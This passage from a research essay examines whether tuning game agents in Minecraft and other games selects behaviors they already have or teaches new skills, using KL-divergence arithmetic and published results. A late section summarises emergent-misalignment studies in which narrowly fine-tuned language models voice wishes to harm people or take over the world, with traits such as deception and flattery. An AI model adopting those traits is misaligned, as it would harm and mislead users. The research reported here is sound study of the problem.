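Since the weights never change, any skill the tuned agent shows must come from computations the policy could already perform. Where GROOT or STEVE-1 improved in familiar settings, it had also succeeded at least occasionally with the original prompt, as the first prediction suggests. STEVE-1 stayed at zero on the two tasks where it started at zero, and where the method had no successes to rank.

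The 2024 text gives one example that goes beyond making an occasional success more frequent. GROOT never completed a task with a trident when prompted with ordinary gameplay clips, so the researchers recorded 20 human demonstrations and adjusted the goal vector by behavior cloning on them. The agent then succeeded a few times. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it already had the ability and lacked only the right prompt. That is plausible, but they report neither the success rate nor the number of earlier attempts, so the original success rate could have been very low rather than zero.

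Language models show a similar pattern. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models and used reinforcement learning to train only one vector per layer, which the network adds to its internal state. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 0.6% to 73.8% on grade-school math, compared with 78.9% when all its weights were trained. Part of that gain probably came from learning the answer format, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a required box. Across the tests, the vectors sometimes beat full tuning and at worst scored about seven percentage points lower. LoRA usually closed most of the gap with full tuning.

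Sinii and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies existing reasoning skills. They base this on the explicit assumption that a vector can strengthen features the network already has but can't create new ones. The argument from Minecraft rests on the same assumption, which seems reasonable for a single vector. However, a trained vector need not resemble any that a real prompt would produce, and it could combine existing skills in a way no one has seen the policy do.

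In a later study of language models, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues found that such a vector in the last layer worked mostly by changing the first word of the answer, for example to "To" or "Step". Comparing the Minecraft policy's actions step by step under the old and new goals would show whether the improvement depends on a few early decisions or on steadier execution throughout.

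The small-data result is also narrower than LIMA's. A thousand examples improved LLaMA's answers to a broad range of requests, while a tuned goal vector improves one Minecraft task. Each new task needs another batch of attempts and another vector. The method finds a better instruction for a known task but doesn't change the policy's general ability to follow instructions.

It is also unclear how well the method works with human judgment. Labels for all 17 tasks in the main results came from game rewards. Zhao and colleagues used human labels for one further task, climbing a hill, with 40 good and 40 bad attempts. The TrueSkill rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0 in familiar settings, with an uncertainty of about 0.9 on each figure, and from 25.1 to 26.0 in changed settings, with an uncertainty of about 1.2 on each. They acknowledge that the ranking is not very certain. On TrueSkill's standard scale,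 the 1.2-point gain in familiar settings means winning only about 58% of comparisons.

They also point out that the agent has to practice, which costs little in a Minecraft simulator but can be expensive or damaging for a physical robot. The revised version tests the method on OpenVLA, a robot-arm policy, using a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO-goal. With ten good and ten bad attempts per task, the method did better than a PPO-based one and as well as GRAPE, another preference method, while ranking the attempts in a simpler way.

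## When does tuning only select existing behavior, and when must it add new skill?

After preference tuning of its goal vector, STEVE-1 still scored zero on the two tasks where it had started at zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a base policy with "at least a marginal capability", because without any successes there is nothing to rank above the failures. Yet in 2022 VPT learned to make diamond pickaxes through reinforcement learning, although the untuned policy never got past making a crafting table. We need a more exact definition of selection to tell whether these two results conflict.

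### What selection costs

Suppose a policy succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs. Pure selection keeps the successful runs in their existing proportions and drops the rest. Each successful run becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original policy is −ln p. No policy that always succeeds can have a smaller one. If q is such a policy, π the original and $\pi_{\text{success}}$ the original restricted to its successful runs, then

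$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = -\ln p + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{success}})$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if q leaves the mix of successful runs unchanged. Certain success therefore costs at least 1.2 nats when p is 0.3 and 4.6 nats when p is 0.01. When p is exactly zero, no finite divergence is enough. Raising the success rate only to some level s costs at least

$$s\ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p}$$

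An agent can't choose where it starts, so its success rate p must be calculated separately for each kind of start. For the fine-tuned Bleeding Edge agent and the right jumppad, p is about 0.6 from the left-hand spawn points and 0.006 from the right-hand ones. Making success certain then requires about 0.5 nats from the left and 5.1 from the right. The average is 2.8, more than twice what the overall rate of 30% suggests. The right-hand figure may rest on only a handful of successes, but the estimate is fairly robust because it depends on the logarithm of p. If the true rate on the right were half or twice as high, the requirement there would be 5.8 or 4.4 nats.

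The same number determines how many runs selection needs. A behavior with probability p appears once in 1/p runs on average, so each additional nat multiplies the number of runs needed by about 2.7. A batch of 360 runs will include, on average, one example of a behavior at 5.9 nats. The 9,600 runs in Bleeding Edge extend this to 9.2 nats, and 1.4 million runs, as in VPT's reinforcement learning, extend it to 14.2. In practice, tuning can select a behavior if the base policy shows it at least a few times in the runs available.

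### What a success rate of zero means

A policy of this kind gives every action some probability, so p is never exactly zero, but it can be extremely small. An agent that pressed the attack button at random half the time would hold it for the 60 consecutive steps needed to break a log about once in 10¹⁸ tries, which corresponds to 42 nats.

STEVE-1 failed at enchanting and combat in all 1,000 evaluation runs before tuning, so its true success rate was very likely below 0.3%. At such a rate, a policy that always succeeds would have a KL divergence of more than 5.8 nats from the original. The result is consistent with a rate of 0.1%, for example. At that rate, a batch of 500 attempts would contain no success about 60% of the time, and preference tuning would have no successful attempt to learn from. STEVE-1's success rate on obsidian also stayed at zero in the changed settings, although it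 occasionally succeeded in the familiar ones.

The skill may still have been present in STEVE-1's weights, because p also depends on the prompt. A better instruction might have produced a few successes, as demonstrations apparently did when GROOT used a trident. The zeros show only that the few hundred attempts contained no successes for ranking to select.

### Reinforcement learning toward a diamond pickaxe

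Baker and colleagues gave the VPT agent ten minutes in a new Minecraft world to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than twenty minutes. The agent had to chop wood, build a crafting table, make wooden and then stone tools, smelt iron in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and dig for diamonds.

The agent received a reward for every item along the way. The base reward was 1 for wooden and stone items, 2 for coal, 4 for iron and 8 for diamond. Each base reward was divided by the number of that item a player would need, so the agent earned an eighth of a point for each of the first eight logs, one point for a crafting table and four for an iron pickaxe.

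Such intermediate rewards can make a very unlikely sequence learnable. Suppose a task has ten stages and the policy has a 10% chance of completing each one. The whole sequence then has a probability of one in ten billion, so an agent rewarded only at the end would almost never get feedback. With a reward at every stage, it succeeds at the first stage once in ten runs. When it has learned that stage, it succeeds at the second once in ten runs, and so on. The agent can then raise the sequence's log-probability by the full 23 nats in steps of 2.3 nats.

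The table shows how far agents got when they started from different policies. "Early-game VPT" is VPT with extra behavior cloning on videos of players starting a new world.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Final reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | Almost zero | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves, no reliable supply of logs |
| VPT | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
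| Early-game VPT | Yes | 25 | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |
| Early-game VPT | None | Well below 25 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

Human players with the same goal and time limit made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best agent was therefore better than these players at making an iron pickaxe, about as good at finding diamonds, and worse at making a diamond pickaxe.

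Baker and colleagues think the agent that started from plain VPT got stuck because it was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the materials. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead attributes the trouble to "phantom crafting", a habit of not completing items, and reports that the agent failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. That is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which the agent mined iron ore, because mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe. Baker and colleagues' explanation fits the measurements better, though nobody measured the chance of smelting directly.

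### Why the KL penalty mattered

In Bleeding Edge, Jelley and colleagues found a KL penalty unnecessary. In the VPT experiment, removing it stopped the agent at the four items that early-game VPT could already obtain before reinforcement learning. The penalty was

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning and π the policy in training. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one used so far. It averages over the actions that the old policy would take, so it becomes large when the new policy nearly stops taking an action that the old one took fairly often. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% at each of roughly 4,000 iterations, to about 0.03 at the end. The agent was thus free to change more and more as training went on.

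The penalty protects skills that the agent isn't using yet. While the agent is still learning to collect logs, it never gets far enough to use a furnace, so no reward reinforces its ability to smelt iron. Without the penalty, updates that improve log collection can erase that ability. By the time the agent has iron ore, its chance of smelting it may have fallen from small to negligible.

This is the strongest evidence that the long training mostly linked skills the policy already had. If reinforcement learning could readily create the later skills, the agent without the penalty should have learned them too, since it received the same rewards. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Baker and colleagues had to lower the learning rate to about a seventh of its usual value for the agent without the penalty. At the usual rate, that agent did not even learn to collect logs. The penalty also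 encouraged exploration by pushing the agent to act like a human player where it had not yet learned which action was best.

A preliminary experiment suggests that an agent's range of behavior matters as well as its initial skill. An agent that had copied house-building recordings could already make wooden and stone tools. It did better at first, but the agent that started from early-game VPT overtook it after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron. Copying one kind of play may have made furnace use rarer, much as the Bleeding Edge agent rarely went right from the right-hand side after fine-tuning.

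It isn't clear whether tuning taught the agent some of the final behavior that looks new, such as digging in efficient patterns and burning old wooden pickaxes as fuel when it moved on to iron tools. Players in the videos may well have done the same, and the paper doesn't report how often the untuned policy did.

### Reinforcement learning on newer cloned policies

*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) trained a cloned Minecraft policy called ROCKET-2 on about 100,000 automatically generated tasks. In each task, the agent sees a picture of the scene from another viewpoint with the target outlined, and must approach, break, use or hunt the target. It is rewarded only for success. The average success rate rose from 7% to 28%, and the rate for archery rose from under 1% to 28%.

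The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can "unleash rare capabilities from pre-training". The size of the shift is consistent with this. Raising the success rate from 7% to 28% requires a shift of at least 0.2 nats, and raising it from 1% to 28% requires at least 0.7. But these success rates are averages over many tasks. A policy that succeeds 7% of the time might solve every task occasionally, or it might solve a few easy ones reliably and never solve the others. In the second case, the increase would have to include tasks the policy could not solve before.

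Before reinforcement learning, ROCKET-2 succeeded only when the picture of the goal differed little from its own view. Afterwards, it succeeded on 48% of tasks where it couldn't see the target from its starting point. Cai and colleagues take the gains on distant targets as a sign that the agent was learning to explore. Training on a mixture of near and distant targets worked better than training on distant ones alone, probably because the near targets gave the agent some early successes, and what it learned from them helped with the distant ones. The −ln p calculation doesn't account for this effect, because it treats every task separately while the network uses the same weights for all of them. Practicing an easier version of a task can therefore make an agent good at a harder version on which it has never succeeded.

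Other results from the same study also suggest that tuning drew on existing abilities. Policies without pretraining failed altogether, and without a KL penalty, performance collapsed late in training. Two other network outputs, which estimate where the target is and whether it is visible, stayed almost as accurate as before even though they were not trained during reinforcement learning. The network's representation of the scene had therefore probably changed little. Skills that earned no reward, such as blocking with a shield, remained rare.

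STEVE-1's success rate stayed near zero under the same training. Cai and colleagues attribute this to its text instructions, which can't specify where a hidden object is. But the low success rate could itself be the reason, since a policy that almost never succeeds gets almost no useful feedback, whatever form its instructions take. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The tuned ROCKET-2 policy also did better outside Minecraft, without further training. When a box hid a ball from a small robot car, the original policy reached the ball in 3 of 12 trials and the tuned one in 8. This difference could be due to chance. The original policy's three successes show that it could already go around the box sometimes. In a simulated rescue task, the agent had to open doors, which Cai and colleagues say it had never learned to do. They suggest further fine-tuning for missing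 skills like this.

Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), first learns to predict Minecraft video from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then learns a cloned policy and a reward model from the same recordings, and practices inside its own predictions rather than in the real game. The agent found diamonds in 0.7% of runs after this practice and 0.0% after cloning alone.

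This is a small change, because going from one success in several thousand runs to seven in a thousand requires a divergence of about 0.01 nats. Practice also began at moments taken from the recordings, so if a recorded player already had an iron pickaxe, the agent could start from there and learn to find diamonds without first making the pickaxe. During practice, Hafner and colleagues trained only small networks on top of the large one that predicts the video. Training the whole model added little, so the large network evidently already had the features the agent needed.

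*KPHarness* (2026) trained a language model that also accepts images to imitate about 765,000 Minecraft trajectories, then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 tasks. Its algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. If only success is rewarded, a group of attempts that all fail provides no signal, so here too, practicing a task cannot improve an agent that never succeeds at it. The paper used no KL penalty, perhaps because the training was short and the learning rate was 200 times lower than VPT's.

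### How much practice each method used

The table compares how much play agents generated during tuning. The figure for Zhao and colleagues assumes that each of the 360 attempts in a round had the same limit as their test runs, 200 steps or ten seconds. The figure for Cai and colleagues is estimated from three days of training at about 500 frames a second.

| Work | Purpose of the practice | Hours of play |
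|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A better goal vector for one Minecraft task | 1 per round |
| Jelley and colleagues | Reaching one jumppad | 27 |
| Cai and colleagues | About 100,000 short Minecraft tasks | 1,800 |
| Baker and colleagues | A diamond pickaxe | 230,000 |

VPT's 1.4 million episodes took about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. Cai and colleagues used 14 GPUs for three days per experiment, and a Bleeding Edge run took about a day on one machine. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, but the difference in compute is consistent with the argument about rare behavior. A goal vector only has to favor attempts that already succeed fairly often, whereas the diamond agent had to keep finding rare successes at successive stages.

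New skill doesn't always require this much practice. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) uses one network to plan in video and another to turn video into key presses and mouse movements. The second network needed 140 hours of the agent's own play. Learning which keys produce which movement probably takes little practice because every moment of play is an example, whether or not the agent succeeds.

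### How to tell linking from learning

Smelting iron would make a good test case. Researchers could give the untuned VPT policy iron ore, a furnace and fuel, run it 1,000 times, and count how often it produces an iron ingot. If it succeeded in 1% of runs, the skill was already present, and reinforcement learning only had to bring the agent to the furnace and make success more common. If it never succeeded, the policy could still have the skill but succeed in fewer than 0.3% of runs.

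A stronger test would remove all footage of furnaces from the pretraining videos and repeat the whole training. If the agent still learned to smelt, it would have gained a skill it could not have copied. The results from the agent that started from random weights don't show whether this is possible, because it never got far enough to need a furnace.

A planner would test the other half of the claim, that training mainly teaches the order of the steps. Zhao and colleagues connected GROOT to JARVIS-1, a planner built on language models, and had it craft wooden items from scratch. With GROOT's weights frozen, it made the hardest of five items in 37.8% of trials with ordinary goals and 64.9% with tuned ones. If untuned VPT could do every step on the way to a diamond when it started each stage with the right materials, long training would have been needed mostly to link the steps and make them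 reliable.

The original and tuned policies could each make 1,000 attempts at the same few hundred ROCKET-2 tasks, with the same worlds and starting points. The clearest evidence of new skill would be tasks that the tuned policy solves often and the original never solves, even when the original starts a few steps from the target.

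## Does more pretraining reduce the tuning data a game agent needs?

If tuning mostly selects among behaviors a policy already has, a policy with more pretraining should need fewer examples. It should have a wider range of behaviors, and its features should make it easier to tell from a few demonstrations which behavior the designer wants. There is some support for this in language models. Jelley and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Hernandez and colleagues that pretraining a transformer has the same effect as enlarging its fine-tuning dataset.

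A direct test on game agents would vary the amounts of both pretraining and tuning data. Researchers could pretrain policies on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours of play, tune each on 3, 30 and 300 demonstrations of a map absent from the pretraining data, and record how many demonstrations each policy needed to succeed 80% of the time. Existing experiments vary only one of these amounts or measure something other than success.

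The prediction could also fail even if tuning only selects among behaviors the agent has already learned. A perfect copy of players who go left 30% of the time still needs a shift of 1.2 nats before it always goes left. More pretraining helps when copying errors have made a behavior rarer in the agent than it is among players. For example, if players do something in 10% of runs and a poor copy does it in 0.1%, a better copy reduces the shift needed from 6.9 nats to 2.3. But if a behavior is rare among the players themselves, it will stay rare even if the agent trains on many more hours of the same play.

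### Larger networks, same 300 trajectories

In Bleeding Edge, Jelley and colleagues varied the network's size but not its pretraining. They trained policies with 4 million, 25 million and 103 million parameters from random weights on the 300 chosen trajectories. The failure rate fell with each increase in size, to about 20% for the largest network.

That is a little surprising, because 300 ten-second trajectories contain only about 30,000 images. The largest network had more than 3,000 parameters per image and could easily have memorized the recordings. But all three networks trained for the same number of updates, and a small network may learn less from each update, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

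The result is mainly useful for interpreting other comparisons. A large network can learn more from a small dataset even without pretraining, so if a large pretrained policy needs fewer demonstrations than a small one, its size may be part of the reason.

Jelley and colleagues also trained these agents with reinforcement learning. The larger ones generally improved faster, though the results varied a lot, and the 25-million-parameter agent already favored the right jumppad before this training. They expect that larger and pretrained agents would also do better with reward models trained on fewer comparisons. They did not test this; every reward model in this experiment was trained on about 500,000 comparisons.

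This reasoning is plausible because the agent without pretraining rarely went left. A designer would have to watch more than 300 of its runs to see 30 that went left, but fewer than 100 of the pretrained agent's. Pretraining could therefore save labeling time even if the reward model needed just as many good examples.

### Predicting actions in Minecraft and Bleeding Edge

In *An Interactive Agent Foundation Model*, Durante, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) compared tuning with and without earlier training on gameplay. Their 277-million-parameter model predicts actions from a written instruction, recent images and earlier actions. They pretrained it on 13.4 million images from Minecraft, Bleeding Edge and two robotics datasets, then tuned it separately for each game.

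The table shows how closely the predicted actions matched human players' actions in 100 held-out videos per game. The measure, BLEU-4, comes from machine translation and counts matching sequences of up to four tokens. A perfect match scores 1.

| Training | Minecraft | Bleeding Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning only | 0.174 | 0.238 |
| Pretraining only | 0.170 | 0.249 |
| Pretraining, then tuning | 0.272 | 0.411 |

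Pretraining improved the tuned model's score by 56% in Minecraft and 73% in Bleeding Edge. Before tuning, the pretrained model was no better than the one without pretraining, as one would expect if it already had the knowledge and tuning brought it out.

A more ordinary explanation is that the model had already seen both games in pretraining. In the robotics experiments, each tuning set contained exactly as many samples as the corresponding pretraining set (1,233,659 in one case and 360,566 in the other), so tuning almost certainly took the pretrained model through the same data another hundred times. If the same was true of the games, the comparison is weak evidence about how pretraining helps with a small amount of new data.

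Both tuned models also began to overfit within five passes through the tuning data. Pretraining did not prevent this, but it doesn't seem to have caused it either. Overfitting shows that further passes over the same examples had stopped helping, but finding out how many examples the model needed would require tuning on smaller portions of the data.

The "tuning only" comparison model also had some pretraining, since it started from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and OPT, a small language model. In the game tests, the models only predicted actions on recorded video, and no agent played a game. The robotics tests did measure success, and there the benefit of pretraining depended heavily on the task. With pretraining, the success rate at the first step rose from 20.6% to 64.8% on one set of tasks, while on the other, moving blocks around a table, it went from 40% to 42%.

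### What scaling laws for cloned agents measure

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's loss falls as its size, data or computing budget grows. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, fitted such laws to policies cloned from Bleeding Edge. Their full dataset covers 8.6 years of play, about 75,000 hours, on seven maps. For the best model at each computing budget C, they use the form

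$$L(C) = c_0\,C^{-c} + E$$

where $c_0$, c and E are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, since nobody can predict a human player perfectly. The rest shrinks by the same proportion each time the budget is multiplied by ten. If c were 0.1, for instance, ten times the computing would remove about a fifth of it.

The laws also show how to divide a larger computing budget, $C$, between a bigger network and more play. For a policy that turns each image into a single list of numbers, as the one in the jumppad experiment does, the best network size grew as $C^{0.66}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.34}$. With ten times the computing, a developer would make the network 4.6 times as large and use 2.2 times as much play. For a policy that splits each image into 540 tokens, the network would be 2.1 times as large, with 4.8 times as much play. These exponents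 are uncertain, since a second way of fitting the curves gave a network-size exponent of 0.47 instead of 0.66 for the first kind of policy.

These results all concern predicting the next action. To argue that better prediction also matters for play, Pearce and colleagues reanalyzed earlier experiments on Atari and the dungeon game NetHack, and found a correlation stronger than −0.94 between loss and score in every game. But the agents in those experiments copied a skilled artificial player with a fixed policy, so predicting its actions better meant playing more like an expert. When an agent learns from thousands of players of every level, better prediction also makes it play more like the bad ones.

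Important decisions can also have little effect on the loss. A ten-second trip to a jumppad involves 1,600 predictions. If the average loss is 0.1 nats per prediction, a made-up but reasonable figure, the total is 160 nats. Knowing which of three equally popular jumppads the player was heading for would reduce that total by at most 1.1 nats, or 0.7%. A network could get the same improvement by predicting small camera movements slightly better.

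Yue, Salia and colleagues extended this work to many 3D games in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026). They recorded more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players and trained policies with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 6% to 100% of the data. The loss on held-out play again followed a power law in the amount of training data.

Play improved much less clearly with policy size. In a simple racing game, the largest policy averaged 36.8 seconds a lap and the smallest 41.1. In a simple shooting game, the largest scored 26.6 on average and the smallest 25.3. With 16 runs per policy, the racing difference is borderline statistically significant and the shooting difference could easily be chance. Both games may have been too easy to reveal differences between the policies. The results also compare policies of different sizes, not different amounts of pretraining.

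Yue and colleagues also describe two ways a policy can have a low loss and still play badly. One is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on a clue that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. Players usually keep doing what they did a twentieth of a second ago, so a policy that sees its own previous actions can predict well by repeating them, without using what's on the screen. In their tests, more data and larger networks made policies rely more on the right clues. This is the best reason to think that scale improves play as well as prediction, but it doesn't show that scale reduces the amount of tuning data needed.

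The other problem was purely technical: the training videos had been compressed and the live images had not. A person would barely notice the difference, but it changed the policy's actions enough to spoil its play, even though the training metrics looked excellent. Some tuning may be needed just to correct such mismatches, however much play the policy has been trained to imitate.

Pearce and colleagues argue that a network has to know more about the game to predict better, so a network that predicts better should be a better starting point for tuning. They leave open how useful their scaling laws are for predicting performance on actual tasks.

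### Tuning on an unseen game

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this question directly. Its policy learned from 40,000 hours of online video covering more than 1,000 games. The videos show the player's controller in a corner of the screen. A separate network read the button presses from it, and the researchers then hid the controller from the policy.

For each of two games, Magne and colleagues left the game out of pretraining, then tuned the policy on different amounts of play from it. They compared this policy with the same architecture trained from scratch with the same data and compute. Pretraining raised the task completion rate by an average of 10% in a top-down dungeon game and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 25% gain would mean going from, say, 40% to 50%.

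With 30 hours of tuning data, the gain from pretraining in the role-playing game was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation, and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. Combat and navigation are common to many games, so the policy could reuse those skills, but it still had to learn the new game's own rules from the tuning data. Action role-playing games make up about 35% of the pretraining hours, and Magne and colleagues think the dungeon game benefited less because similar games are scarce in the data.

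The amount of tuning data that pretraining saves depends on how quickly extra data improves the policy, so a designer can't calculate the saving from these figures. Suppose pretraining raises success from 40% to 50% with 30 hours of tuning data. Without pretraining, the policy would need 60 hours to reach 50% if each doubling of the data adds ten percentage points, but 960 hours if each doubling adds only two.

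Thirty hours is also a lot of data for testing the small-data prediction. It is 36 times the 50 minutes used to tune the Bleeding Edge agent, and enough for more than 10,000 ten-second demonstrations. Pretraining could well help more with 30 minutes of data, because a network starting from scratch would have very little to learn from, but that range remains untested.

More pretraining video does not always produce a better policy. Magne and colleagues started with 71,000 hours of video, but a policy trained on all of it too often pressed no buttons. They therefore kept only stretches in which the player was active at least half the time, which removed 45% of the video.

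Robotics researchers have varied the amount of pretraining while keeping the tuning the same, a comparison missing from research on games. As *HumanScale* (2026) increased pretraining from 100 to 5,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people, the tuned robot policy's error in predicting actions fell steadily, even on tasks absent from the tuning data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) measured success instead, and found that it was high in familiar conditions regardless of the amount of pretraining but kept rising with more pretraining in unfamiliar scenes. Adding new tasks and scenes along with the hours helped more than adding hours alone.

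If the same holds for games, the jumppad task was poorly suited to showing the benefit of pretraining, because the agent was tuned and tested on the same small island. More recordings of that map might also help less than the same number of hours from the other six maps. But the size of the effect may be very different in games, because a robot policy that learns from videos of people faces a much larger difference between its training data and its task than an agent copying players of the same game.

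### Agents that start from a vision-language model

Many of the newest game agents begin as vision-language models, which are trained on huge collections of text and images before any recorded play. Such a model may have already learned from written guides that iron has to go into a furnace. When it learns a game from little data, it is hard to tell how much of its ability came from recorded play and how much from text.

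In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on 307 hours of play from 518 browser games, an average of 36 minutes per game. Programs written by a coding agent produced most of the play, and another vision-language model produced the rest. The average progress score rose from 14.3% to 31.2% on 50 games left out of the training, and from 30.0% to 53.1% on a separate set of 34 browser games. An agent gets partial credit for what it achieves before failing, so these are not success rates.

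This is impressive for such a small amount of play, and the agent received no tuning on the test games. But at every step it got a written instruction and a description of what each key does, so it could use its knowledge of language to work out the controls. A policy cloned from play alone would have to learn them by example. Part of the training data also contained written reasons for each action. The result supports the view that broad pretraining makes a small amount of tuning more effective, but most of that pretraining data wasn't play.

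The same difficulty applies to three other agents. Game-TARS combines contractors' recordings with reasoning data, totaling 20,000 hours according to Magne and colleagues. Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 around its Gemini model. According to a blog post by Daniel Hussey, Lumine starts from a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and its success rates were already leveling off after several thousand hours of play. If that is right, extra play brings diminishing returns for such agents. But the post understates NitroGen's data by a factor of four, so its numbers need checking. A plateau also wouldn't show whether tuning needed less data.

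To separate the effects of pretraining on gameplay and pretraining on text and images, researchers could tune four versions of the same network on the same new game. One version would start from random weights, and the others would be pretrained on gameplay only, text and images only, or both. Ideally, the game would have invented rules that no written guide describes.

For agents trained from play alone, NitroGen is the most informative of the recent systems. It takes no text input, but its image encoder had learned from captioned pictures. Unless the comparison model started with the same trained encoder, the gains of 10% and 25% did not come entirely from play, and some of them came from the pictures. The evidence free of this doubt comes from two older, narrower comparisons, jumppad and STEVE-1, in which pretraining on play clearly helped. Both compared a great deal of pretraining with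 none, so they can't show whether a designer with 1,000 hours of play would need fewer demonstrations after collecting 10,000.

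## Why does selecting behavior from play data differ from selecting a persona in a language model?

More recorded play gives a policy more players to copy, much as more text gives a language model more kinds of people to imitate. One explanation is that a little tuning changes a language model's behavior so broadly because it selects one of these people, and the rest of the behavior follows. If so, the effect of a little tuning on a policy cloned from play may depend on whether the policy has learned something like a set of characters or only many separate habits.

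### Characters in text

A persona is a coherent character that a language model can adopt and that shapes its answers across many topics. Much of the text people write is about people, and working out what the speaker is like helps to predict the next line of a speech, a forum argument or a novel.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) compares a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it, but a chatbot in the same role never settles on one. Many objects fit its answers so far, and each new answer rules some out. The paper suggests that many characters similarly fit the start of a conversation, and every further line narrows the range. It doesn't claim that the network explicitly represents these characters.

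Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to tuning. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and tuning refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. In simplified form, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a mixture over characters z:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

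A training example then acts as evidence about the character, and scales the weight of each z in proportion to how likely that character was to give the answer. Suppose 1% of the weight is on a malicious programmer who hides a security hole in half of their programs, and 99% is on an honest one who leaves a hole in 1% of theirs. One program with a hole raises the malicious programmer's weight to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Real fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights in small steps and doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation shows why a change of character might need very little data.

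### How narrow tuning changes unrelated answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The mixture formula predicts this because an honest programmer and a malicious one would both write this code for a teacher who asked for it, so the example favors neither.

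The shift can also be harmless. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

Researchers have also looked for personas inside the networks. Anthropic's *persona vectors* work identified patterns of activity that control character traits, such as a tendency to flatter users or make things up. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

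*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a more direct intervention on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Harmful data from four unrelated fields acted through the same few directions in the model's internal state, and these directions existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to the original model produced it.

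The persona account still has competitors. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that models learn the broad change because it is easier for training to find than the narrow one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Narrow tuning can clearly have broad effects, but their size and how much personas explain them are less certain. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is.

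### Recordings show what players did

The same mixture formula can be written for a cloned policy, with the screen as x, the next action as y and the kind of player as z. But recordings of play contain much less information about z than text does. A story about a villain usually describes what the villain wants, and other characters comment on it. A recording of someone running at three opponents shows only the run. The player may be brave, may be a beginner who has not noticed the danger, or may be luring the opponents toward a teammate. Watching several matches might reveal which, but a network can usually predict the next button press without distinguishing these cases, so training does little to make it represent motives.

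Recordings also don't link a playing style to words that describe it. STEVE-1 needed MineCLIP for that link. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes how to build one for chess. The base policy has 210 million parameters and learned from 1.07 billion human games with no text input. To add a text input, Badanin had a large language model describe one side's playing style in about three million games. A smaller model learned from most of these descriptions to write its own, and the resulting dataset has five descriptions for each of 30 million sides.

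The policy trained on this data responds to requests such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". When asked to castle queenside and attack with its pawns, it castled queenside in 94% of games against the chess program Stockfish, up from 13%. Badanin then trained it further on comparisons. Each one paired a human game with two descriptions, one that matched it and one from another game, rather than pairing a good move with a bad one. This raised the share of games with an early queen trade from 53% to 67% when the prompt asked for one, with no measurable loss of strength.

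The result shows that a cloned policy can learn to select styles by description. But Badanin's fine-tuning used about 135 million descriptions to teach a link between descriptions and styles that a language model already learns from ordinary text. A language model wrote these descriptions from features measured on the board, so they record what players did but can't show why a particular person did it.

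### How much can three seconds reveal?

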